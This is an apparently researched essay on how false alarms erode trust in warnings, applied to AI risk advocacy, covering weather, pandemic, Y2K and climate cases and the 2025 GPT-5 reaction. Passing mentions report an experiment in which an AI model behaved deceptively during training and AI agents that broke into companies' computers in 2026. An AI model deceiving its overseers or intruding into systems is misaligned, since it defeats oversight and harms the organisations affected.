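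Whether real listeners are as bad with numbers as the villagers is less clear. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 people to imagine consulting a financial advisor about a stock. Some read that the stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, and others that it had "about a 20% chance". They then learned what had happened and rated the advisor. When the stock rose after all, the advisor who had said 20% kept more credibility. When it didn't rise, which both forecasts had implied was more likely, the one who had said "unlikely" came out ahead. (With "likely" and "about a 70% chance", the wording made no difference.)

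Collins and Mandel attribute this to the way "a 20% chance" draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen, which makes it sound a little like a recommendation to buy. After several quiet years, an advocate who gave a 20% chance of catastrophe might therefore get less credit than one who had called catastrophe unlikely, although calling it unlikely would have persuaded hardly anyone to prepare.

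More encouragingly, studies reviewed in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) suggest that probabilities written as numbers can offset the damage from false alarms. Numbers also work better than graphics, which are prone to what the paper calls the deterministic construal error, in which people take a picture of what might happen for a picture of what will. People with little education benefit from numbers as much as graduates do. If so, most listeners can cope with "10%" when they hear it, and the greater risk is that a headline writer or a colleague will leave it out.

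*Cry Wolf or Equivocate* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) also supports stating the probability. In its main laboratory study, 240 students each played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of a loss in that round, some a recommendation, some both, and some neither. Recommendations worked better when the right choice was the one players would sensibly have made without a forecast. Probabilities were better at getting players to depart from that choice, partly because players lost faith in firm recommendations after false alarms. Giving both captured most of the benefits of each.

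AI risk advocates usually ask people to depart from what they would otherwise do, so on this evidence they should state a probability along with their advice. But conditions in the game were far more favorable to forecasters than they would be in politics. The probabilities were correct, losses came up about half the time, and players learned the result at once. Players also had 100 rounds of practice, which is impossible with human extinction.

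### When a warning is worth its cost

A warner also has to decide how likely a danger must be to justify a warning. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) assigns rough dollar values to the fable. Six villagers who each give up an hour's work at $10 lose $60, and a wolf that kills three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting avoids, which here is $60/$600, or 10%. Up to 90% of his shouts could then be false alarms, but the villagers stopped responding when the rate was about 67%.

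This simple rule leaves out the effect on the boy's next warning. Let p be the chance of harm, r the chance that people act on the warning, and K the *credibility cost*, the harm that a false alarm does by making people less likely to act on later warnings. Staying silent has an expected cost of pL. If the boy warns, there are three costs to add up:

- People act with probability r and pay C, for an expected cost of rC.
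- People ignore him with probability 1 − r, and the harm may still come, for an expected cost of (1 − r)pL.
- There was never any danger, with probability 1 − p, and he loses credibility, for an expected cost of (1 − p)K.

Warning is cheaper than silence when

p > (rC + K) ÷ (rL + K).

When C = 1, L = 100 and r = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 50, or 1%, if false alarms do not damage credibility (K = 0). If K is 5, the threshold rises to 5.5 ÷ 55, or 10%. So if the loss of credibility is a twentieth as bad as the disaster, the danger has to be ten times as likely before a warning is worthwhile.

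A small loss of trust can produce a K of about 5. Suppose the false alarm lowers the chance that people act on one later warning from 50% to 40%, and the later danger has an even chance of being real. Acting on that warning would save 50 on average and use up 1, for a net benefit of 49. The lost trust therefore reduces the expected benefit by 0.1 × 49, or 4.9.

Advocates sometimes reply that extinction is so bad that credibility hardly matters by comparison. This is true only if the present danger is much worse than any later one they will need to warn about, or if this is the last chance to prevent it. If the later danger is just as bad, K grows along with L. If both disasters were ten times as bad in this example, K would rise to about 50, which would leave the threshold at about 9%. The threshold also rises as people become less willing to listen. With K = 5 and only a one-in-ten chance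 that anyone will act, the threshold is 34%, so an advocate who has already lost trust has more reason to keep quiet about the next danger.

For simplicity, the formula assumes that acting in time prevents the harm completely, that everyone measures costs on the same scale, that the wording of the warning does not affect r, and that people give the warner credit when a precaution works. If they instead mistook every success for a false alarm, the threshold at K = 5 would rise only to about 10.5%. The formula also leaves out the trust that experts would surely lose if they kept quiet before a disaster, and including that loss would lower the threshold. K can also vary with what the warner does afterwards. According to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning.

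Some advocates think people worry far too much about credibility. They argue that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a wasted trip up the hill, villagers should accept as many as 99 false alarms to stop one wolf attack. If the village allows its lookout only one mistake, a lookout who thinks the chance of a wolf is 5% will wait until it is 95%, and the warning will come too late. These advocates would rather keep detailed records of people's predictions and score them, so that a warner loses credit in proportion to the error.

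A shepherd and the neighbors he warns may not have the same amount to lose. Suppose a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm for the shepherd, but only ten times as bad for his neighbors, who own fewer sheep and have other work to do. If the chance of a wolf is 2%, he could sensibly shout and they could sensibly stay at home. Advocates who think humanity's future is at stake and legislators who have to win an election in two years are in a similar position. Scoring predictions would help them agree on the probability, but even then they could disagree about whether to act.

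This is one reason Roulston and Smith favor giving the probability and letting listeners decide. A forecaster who only says "act now" assumes what acting would cost other people and how many false alarms they will tolerate. Roulston and Smith also modeled what happens if forecasters issue warnings without probabilities and people comply less as false alarms become more common. In one case, where acting cost a hundredth of the loss, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning was about 30% instead of 1%, and using it cut expected costs by more than half.

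In the same model, however, holding back warnings until the forecaster was fairly sure saved less than 5% when high-probability forecasts were rare and listeners were very intolerant of false alarms. Such listeners respond only when the forecaster is almost certain, which hardly ever happens. AI catastrophe looks more like this second case, so advocates who stayed silent to protect their credibility might not gain much from it.

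### Whether a safe step makes the next one safer

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends repeated warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* by imagining a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, and the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. The doctor had warned only that each higher dose might kill him.

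Alexander thinks critics of AI regulation make the patient's mistake. Some of them said that advocates had worried about models trained with 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵, and had been wrong each time. In his view, advocates were only saying that nobody had checked the next step. He works through a similar case with Western arms supplies to Ukraine. Suppose one theory is that each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking Russia into using a nuclear weapon, another is that there is no such chance, and both are equally likely at first. After three deliveries without a nuclear attack, the probability of the first theory has fallen only from 50% to 48.5%.

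He doesn't excuse every repeated warning. His example of a bad one comes from "Penny Panic", who says before each election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. The risk doesn't grow with each election the way the risk of poisoning grows with a larger dose, so she can't claim to be approaching a threshold. Listeners should lose trust in her slowly if she gives a 2% chance each time, and fast if she gives 98%.

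In Alexander's analogy, a scaling stall would keep the patient on the same dose for years. If the best AI systems of 2027 were still the best in 2032, people would have learned a good deal about the safety of those systems but very little about anything more capable. By his reasoning, the quiet years would not be a reason to relax when progress resumed. Advocates would also be wrong to say that the danger had grown each year simply because time had passed.

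The best objection is that Alexander assumes there is a fatal dose. He says it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. Most critics would probably agree, but they doubt that AI will ever kill everyone or take control, and there is no earlier case of that to learn from. Each safe step is some evidence that the threshold doesn't exist. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that a hidden whole number lies between 1 and 100, and then learn that it is above 99. It is still probably 100, but the chance that it was never in the range has risen from 0.1% to about 9%. A critic who started with more doubt would end up well above 9%.

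Each generation of AI that is released without causing serious harm might make the next one safer, because companies and governments get practice at defending themselves before a stronger one arrives. That practice helps only if the next generation isn't too big a jump in capability, and after a stall the jump might be too big.

### Which AI warnings have already failed

In late 2024 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. An advocate who had heard this accusation many times then asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had proved false. Nobody gave an example that qualified. This is weak evidence that no such prediction exists, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the advocate's followers were disproportionately on the advocate's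 side of the debate. Still, citing one would have been an easy way for the accusers to support their claim.

People often cite OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, over concerns about misinformation and other misuse, which it wanted time to study. The company did not predict extinction or say that harm would follow by any date. At worst, it overestimated a fairly ordinary risk and withheld a product for some months. Under the threshold formula, a false alarm that does so little harm is worth risking.

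The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause gave no date for a catastrophe. Neither did the one-sentence statement on extinction that many AI scientists and executives signed that May, nor the *Time* article in which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a much longer halt. The companies didn't pause, more powerful models followed, and no catastrophe has happened. That would refute a prediction of certain disaster, but it is what someone who thought there was a 5% chance of disaster would have expected. The letter did sound urgent, however, and readers could reasonably have thought that its signatories believed the chance was higher.

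Yudkowsky's warning is hard to score because he thinks AI could improve itself rapidly and overpower humanity but has repeatedly refused to say when. His refusal may be an honest admission of ignorance, but it means that a year in which this doesn't happen can't clearly count against him, and listeners can reasonably give him less credit as a result.

Advocates have done worse when proposing rules. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations as possible threats to human existence if their goals were badly wrong. It wanted developers to pause work on, or even withdraw, any such model that they could not show to be trustworthy. Companies had already released models above the lower limit, including Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download. The low limit made harmless products sound like possible threats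 to humanity, and critics have reason to bring it up, although a proposed rule isn't a forecast and a cautious regulator will sometimes set a limit too low.

Some advocates also exaggerate other people's findings. After researchers published an experiment in which an AI model behaved deceptively during training, a popular Twitter account told its followers it was a sign they might be dead soon, without explaining that the researchers had set up the situation. Other advocates disagreed about whether this was a fair summary. Of the examples in this record, this is the closest to crying wolf, and it could make people trust the researchers less even though they had been careful.

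The search found some badly chosen limits and some overheated publicity, but no dated prediction of catastrophe that had failed. It predates most of the confident forecasts of 2025 and 2026, and *AI 2027* has revised its dates since publication. As of early December 2026, the deadlines for the main dated claims had not passed. The six months in which Christiano saw a reasonable chance of disaster end in May 2027, and Kokotajlo's forecast of an intelligence explosion runs to the end of that year. The advocate who ran the search set a later deadline for the whole movement, writing that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf.

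## What false alarms in weather, health and other fields have done to trust

No dated prediction of AI catastrophe is known to have failed yet, so nobody can measure how people would treat someone whose prediction did fail. Storm warnings are often false alarms, and researchers have studied the effects for decades. Mistaken or exaggerated pandemic warnings are more like warnings about AI, but there have been only a few, and most of the evidence about them comes from official inquiries and newspaper investigations.

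### Laboratory experiments

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the best-known early experiments on false alarms and described them in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He warned volunteers that they were about to get an electric shock, called it off, and then warned them again. Their heart rates suggested that they were less afraid the second time. One false alarm can therefore reduce fear, but the experiments didn't test whether it makes people take fewer precautions, because the volunteers had no real precautions to take.

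In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students during a demanding computer task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were real. A student who responds to a random quarter of the alarms will ignore three-quarters of the real ones.

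*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a task in which 354 students each managed a company that kept roads free of ice for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most of the students received advice from a computer program. LeClerc and Joslyn varied the number of false alarms by changing how high the chance of freezing had to be before the program recommended salt.

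| Program recommended salt at | Nights it did so | False alarms | Freezes it missed (of 18) | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% chance | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% chance | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% chance | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students who saw the advice made the recommended choice no more often than students who never saw it. The nine extra false alarms that separate the top two rows cut the advice's influence on decisions by about two-thirds. The program that seldom recommended salt earned the most trust, although it missed more than half the freezes, but it had no influence on decisions. An AI risk advocate who warns only when nearly certain might also be trusted but have no influence.

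Adding the probability of a freeze to the advice helped students more than reducing false alarms did. Among students whose program used the correct 20% rule, adding the probability closed almost half the gap between their average costs and the lowest achievable costs. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% to reduce false alarms made no significant difference to costs, trust or compliance.

In a related experiment, though, when the chance of freezing was just high enough to justify salting (about 17% to 23%), students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. A one-in-five chance apparently seemed too small to act on. When the probability came with advice, students salted about as often as those who saw only the temperature forecast.

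LeClerc and Joslyn also tried explaining false alarms in advance, telling some students that the advice would often seem wrong on a particular night but would save money over the whole winter. These students trusted the advice no more than the other students did and made no better decisions. In this series of experiments, students typically followed the program for three nights before giving up on it. When inaccurate forecasts came first and good ones later, trust did not recover within the experiment. These results are discouraging for any advocate who plans to explain, after a quiet decade, that a 20% warning always meant the event probably wouldn't happen.

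Even laboratory results differ. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) lists driving-simulator studies in which false alarms made people comply less with warnings and others in which compliance barely changed. It also lists one in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a danger.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

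In the United States, about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms. The share varies from place to place, and Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to look for a cry-wolf effect in deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004. After controlling for other differences, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They did not know what the victims had done when they heard the warning, so they could only infer that people had stopped taking shelter.

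Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 residents of counties where tornado warnings had been issued, within a month of each event. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter. The correlation was weak, at about −0.20, but a relationship remained after the researchers controlled for family circumstances, trust and the number of tornadoes.

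Yet most of the same people underestimated how often they got false alarms. Almost 65% put the frequency at one or two on a ten-point scale, though the actual false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. A county's actual ratio did not predict what its residents thought it was. Either false alarms made people complacent without their noticing how frequent the alarms were, or something else about those counties explains the difference. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their result.

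In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) report four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The share of a county's tornado warnings that were false didn't predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take it. One possible reason is that almost everyone in the region lives with false alarms. The average share was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. People who follow the weather closely may also be more likely both to notice false alarms and to take shelter.

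Other surveys also had mixed results. According to Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022), Ripberger and colleagues found that higher false alarm ratios made people think false alarms were more common and trust the National Weather Service less, while Lindell and colleagues found no effect on whether people intended to shelter. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) also covered failures to warn and found that these reduced trust too, so forecasters can't protect their reputation just by warning less.

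The effect of a single false alarm is easier to study with hurricanes, because evacuating takes a good deal of time and money. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered residents to leave the coast before Hurricane Bertha in July and again before Hurricane Fran in September. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports interviews that Dow and Susan Cutter held with 271 people in two South Carolina resorts less than two weeks after Fran. Of these people, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, the stronger storm. About three-quarters made the same decision both times. Asked about the next hurricane, 21% said they would stay. Most of that group thought their homes were safe, and only a few blamed false alarms.

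Residents had less confidence in the officials who had ordered the evacuations. Between 15% and 18% named the Weather Channel as the most reliable source, compared with 6% to 8% for the governor's office. Among the 48% who said that leaving next time would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned official orders. Dow concluded that false alarms had little effect on decisions to evacuate but had significantly reduced officials' credibility. The second conclusion is less secure, because she had no measure of their credibility from before Bertha. Still, people may continue to fear a danger while paying less attention to those who warned them about it.

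These field studies differ from the salting experiment in ways that could explain their smaller and less consistent effects. The students had one source of advice and learned every morning whether it had been right. They made 60 decisions within about an hour, which gave them many chances to get annoyed. Residents of South Carolina could watch the storm on television, talk to their neighbors, and judge whether this hurricane looked worse than the last. Nobody officially tells people in tornado country that a warning was a false alarm, and many never find out. Residents who ignore a warning also might die, rather than just lose imaginary money as the students did, which could make them put up with more false alarms.

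Field researchers also can't assign false alarms at random, so differences between places or storms can hide a real effect or produce a spurious one. Fran was stronger than Bertha, and more people might have left if Bertha had hit. Frequent false alarms probably do reduce people's response somewhat, though less reliably in ordinary life than in an experiment.

### The swine flu that did not spread

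Most AI risk advocates warn of a catastrophe that has never happened, so research on weekly tornado warnings may not apply to them. The American swine flu program of 1976 is probably the closest historical case of a government acting on an urgent warning of a disaster that didn't happen.

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Around 200 other soldiers had caught it. David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the entire country before the next winter. Manufacturers needed months to produce the vaccine, so the government could not wait for a second outbreak. President Gerald Ford announced the program on March 24, six weeks after scientists identified the virus.

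In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study the government commissioned after the program ended, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg found that the experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%. Nobody gave Ford a number. Officials described the danger as a strong possibility, and by the time the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget director, the warning had become a projection that the virus would kill a million Americans that year.

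The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, but the government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn. It suspended the program in December after officials found that the vaccine seemed to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. There was about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. In early 1977 the incoming health secretary, Joseph Califano, removed Sencer from his job.

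It is hard to say how much of the damage came from the false alarm itself. If the vaccine had been harmless, officials might have been forgiven for being too careful when the pandemic failed to appear. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it. The country could have stored the doses and waited for another outbreak, and it would have lost much less if none came.

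Sencer's career also recovered, and he became New York City's health commissioner in 1982. He had lost his earlier position soon after a single false alarm, for reasons that included politics and a precaution that caused harm. The Center for Disease Control kept its central role in fighting epidemics.

### The 2009 pandemic and the slow response to Ebola

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an influenza pandemic on June 11, 2009, after a new H1N1 virus spread from North America to other regions. The WHO defined a pandemic by how widely a virus was spreading, and most people who caught this one were mildly ill. Governments had already ordered large amounts of vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated about six million people.

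Calling this a false alarm is only partly fair. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and researchers later estimated that the virus had killed roughly 284,000 people in its first year, many of them young. The pandemic was real, but it was much less severe than governments had prepared for. People who took "pandemic" to mean a repeat of 1918 thought the WHO had been wrong.

Critics also suspected the WHO's motives in declaring swine flu a pandemic in 2009. In June 2010 the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that some of the scientists who had advised the WHO on pandemic planning had financial ties to drug companies. The WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. In Switzerland, researchers surveyed some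 600 people in 2009 and again in 2010, and found that trust had fallen in almost all the institutions they asked about, including the WHO. They could not tell how much of the fall was due to the pandemic being mild and how much was due to the stories about drug companies.

The WHO's own review committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 program, reported in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the declaration, but criticized the WHO's secrecy and confusing definitions. It also warned that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic and proposed a $100 million emergency fund, which governments did not create before the next crisis.

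That crisis was Ebola, which health officials identified in Guinea in March 2014. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, called the outbreak unprecedented within days and said in June that it was out of control. The WHO declared an international emergency only on August 8. More than 11,000 people eventually died. Commentators have often argued that the criticism of 2009 had made the WHO afraid of overreacting again.

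This is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is weak. Internal documents published by the Associated Press in 2015 show that WHO staff discussed an emergency declaration in early June 2014, and that senior officials worried about angering the affected countries, hurting their economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. The organization had also cut its budget for outbreaks and crises from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15. And it declared an international emergency over polio in May 2014, three months before it did so over Ebola, which suggests that the memory of 2009 had not made it unwilling to declare emergencies.

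Fear of a false alarm is better documented at Nevado del Ruiz, a Colombian volcano. Its 1985 eruption sent mudflows into the town of Armero, and the disaster killed more than 23,000 people. Scientists had mapped the danger weeks earlier. The geologist Barry Voight later concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the economic and political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) notes that missed eruptions have brought lasting criticism, while a costly precautionary evacuation at another volcano in 1976 was later judged to have been justified. That may reassure people deciding whether to warn, but the judgment came with hindsight, and officials have to withstand any criticism in the years before it.

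An alarm can also pass with little effect on anyone. In August 2024 the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first "megaquake advisory" after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake, and it ended the special precautions a week later when nothing unusual had followed, as ABC News reported in *Japan ends 'megaquake' special caution week after finding no immediate risk*. A seismologist quoted by KEYT said the chance of a huge earthquake the next day had perhaps risen from one in 1,000 to one in a few hundred. Another seismologist, Robert Geller, warned that repeated advisories of this sort would be crying wolf. But *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, by Ohtani and Hayashi, found in an internet survey that the advisory had little effect on people's preparations, which suggests that it wasted little of their effort.

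### When preparation makes a warning look wrong

The work to fix two-digit dates in software before 2000 shows a different way for people who warn of a danger to lose credit. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on it. When the new year began without a disaster, those who had called for the work could say it had succeeded, and skeptics could say it had been unnecessary.

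Both sides of the debate over whether the Y2K repairs were necessary had some evidence. In Sheffield, England, an unrepaired Y2K error in a hospital computer gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. But Italy and South Korea had prepared much less than the United States and had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that many Australian schools and small businesses had also done little to prepare and avoided serious problems. Defenders of the repairs replied that such organizations relied less on old custom-built software and benefited from products that American companies had already repaired. The repairs probably prevented serious failures in some systems and wasted money on others.

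A scaling stall would put AI risk advocates in a weaker position than the programmers, who could show the faulty code they had repaired. The danger would recede without anyone having prevented it, so advocates could not honestly claim success. They might be tempted to credit whatever rules were in force at the time. Engineers who knew why progress had stopped would know that this was wrong, and the advocates would deserve to lose trust.

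In another respect the advocates' position would be stronger. Once January 2000 had passed, the original fault could do little further damage, so it no longer mattered much whether people believed the programmers. The advocates' credibility would still matter after a stall, because someone might find a better method of building AI.

### Climate deadlines that passed

Climate change offers the best record of what happens to a cause when some of its supporters give dates for catastrophe. In their 2021 paper *Apocalypse Now?*, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe dating from around the first Earth Day in 1970 onward. By the end of 2020, the deadlines for 48 of them (61%) had passed without the predicted disaster.

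Rode and Fischbeck found that scientists were more likely than other forecasters to mention uncertainty, but journalists and campaigners tended to leave it out when they repeated a prediction. They also pointed out that the public can only see predictions of the end of civilization fail, because nobody would be around to see one come true. In their view, each failure makes it harder for scientists to persuade people of the underlying risk.

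They did not test that last claim on the public. They also deliberately collected extreme predictions, so the 61% doesn't measure how reliable climate science is in general. Ordinary climate forecasts have done well. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 published projections of global temperature with what happened, and found that 14 were consistent with the observed warming once they allowed for differences in emissions. Climate scientists could therefore answer a failed prophecy with a good record on something people can measure. During a scaling stall, AI forecasters who had predicted rapid progress would lack such a record for those years.

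Public opinion doesn't show a general loss of belief either. In Gallup's polls, more Americans worried a great deal about global warming around 2020 than around 1990, though Democrats had become much more worried and Republicans less worried. Failed deadlines gave opponents plenty to quote and may have hardened opinions that people already held for other reasons. But many people still became more concerned as the world grew warmer. If AI progress stalled, AI risk advocates would have no such visible trend to point to.

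### What differs when the warning is about AI

The number of false alarms matters. The students who salted roads less often had experienced dozens of them, and residents of tornado country may hear several in a year. If an advocate predicts an intelligence explosion in 2027 and it doesn't happen, that single failure should, on this evidence, have only a modest effect on ordinary listeners. However, the public might count each headline as a separate alarm. Politicians can also react more sharply than the public, as they did in Sencer's case.

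People will probably hear more about failed AI warnings than about failed tornado warnings. A resident who never learns that no tornado formed has no reason to lose trust. A prediction of AI catastrophe stays online with its date attached, and people who oppose regulation have a strong incentive to remind others when the date passes. The field studies may therefore understate how much false alarms would reduce trust in AI warnings. They may overstate it for conditional or loosely worded warnings, since people will argue for years about whether those have failed.

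Political division could matter more than the false alarm itself. When Hurricane Irma approached Florida in 2017, Rush Limbaugh and other conservative commentators suggested that the media were exaggerating hurricanes. Elisa Long, Keith Chen and Ryne Rohla later used smartphone location data to compare neighbors who had faced the same storm and the same official warnings. They found that likely Trump voters were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to evacuate than likely Clinton voters, and that there was no comparable gap in hurricanes before those remarks. If parties divide over AI, a stall might confirm one side's suspicions and leave the other side's fears mostly intact, and the change would not show up in average levels of trust.

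The 2009 flu pandemic is a better guide than any storm warning to how an AI stall might affect trust, because commercial interests were involved. A weather forecaster doesn't profit from a tornado, but AI companies sell the systems that their leaders say could be catastrophic. The WHO's critics found that some of its advisers had financial ties to drug companies, and the suspicion remained even after a committee cleared the organization. After a stall, reporters could easily find similar ties between AI companies and the researchers who had warned about AI, many of whom have worked for the companies or taken grants from people who invested in them.

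## The perceived slowdown of 2025 and the renewed alarm of 2026

In August 2025 many people decided that AI progress had slowed, and two White House advisers said that the warnings about it had been wrong. A year later, AI agents had broken into several companies' computers, and the heads of the largest AI developers were about to call for a slowdown. This period shows how critics and advocates behaved when a stall seemed to have begun, but it can't show what a scaling stall would do, because AI kept improving throughout.

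### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set very high expectations for GPT-5. He compared it to a PhD-level expert in every subject and told a podcaster that it had made him feel useless, as Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* recounts. Many people expected a big step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do whatever humans can.

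When GPT-5 came out on August 7, much of the anger was about its tone. Users found it colder than GPT-4o, and one compared it to an overworked secretary. According to Willison (2025), OpenAI also removed the older models from a customer's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived, with no notice period. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. The release also had technical bugs.

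OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. According to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025), Altman told reporters over dinner that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout". He also said at the dinner that investors were overexcited about AI, and that OpenAI had better models it couldn't offer because it lacked the computing capacity. His remark about investors made a stall sound more likely, while the claim about better models had the opposite effect, though a chief executive with a disappointing product would probably say that anyway. Leicht thought Altman was talking about a bubble to protect his own credibility before a crash, and that policymakers could see this.

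### What the tests showed

GPT-5 was a modest improvement on the models that came just before it. According to Wildeford's *GPT-5*, it did about as well as Google's and xAI's best models on PhD-level science questions and failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on a set of abstract puzzles. It set a new record on advanced mathematics, but only about as high as the existing trend implied.

GPT-5 was a very large improvement on GPT-4, which had been released more than two years earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic gains both times on the tests that people cared about in each period. But the public saw the first jump almost all at once, because OpenAI released only one intermediate model between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It released several between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and competitors released many more,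 so in August 2025 people were comparing GPT-5 with a model they had been using in July.

Progress continued over the following months. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 scored about 150 on its Capabilities Index in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 154 in November. It later calculated that the top score had risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take people 214 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, the figure was 320 minutes. These estimates are rough, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks, and it later lowered recent scores by up to 20%. But an increase of about half in less than four months does not look like a stall.

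### The White House response

Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. ("Doomer" is a mocking name for risk advocates that some of them have adopted.) Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

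Sacks's post, reprinted in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), was more careful than its opening suggests. Sacks did not mention GPT-5. He said that doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and become a superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models scored about the same, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. He praised the progress and admitted that the situation could change.

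This was reasonable evidence that no take-off had happened by August 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether one would happen later. In *AI 2027*, the best-known take-off story, rival companies' public models have matched one of the leader's earlier models by early 2026, and the take-off comes the following year. Close competition in 2025 was therefore to be expected under both Sacks's view and the scenario.

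Krishnan made a stronger claim with less support. A month later, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) complained in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* that GPT-5 was the only reason anyone had heard Krishnan give for it. One product is weak evidence about the whole field, because a company can botch a release while its competitors, or its own unreleased models, keep improving. The name was also partly a marketing decision. A commentator Mowshowitz quoted pointed out that OpenAI could have called its o3 model GPT-5 four months earlier, or waited about four months and used the name for the more advanced system that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

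A disappointing flagship model is some evidence of a stall. Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has stalled, and that a flagship model would disappoint people 80% of the time during a stall and 30% of the time otherwise, because companies exaggerate. After a disappointing release, the policymaker's estimate of the chance of a stall should rise to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%. That might justify asking for a briefing, but it is far from proof.

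Sacks and Krishnan also treated one kind of forecast as the view of everyone who warns about AI, and academic critics did something similar. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) says that *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both assert that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. But *AI 2027* has a second ending in which people slow down and keep control, and the book's title is a conditional warning. Yudkowsky gives no date, and Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years had barely begun when GPT-5 came out.

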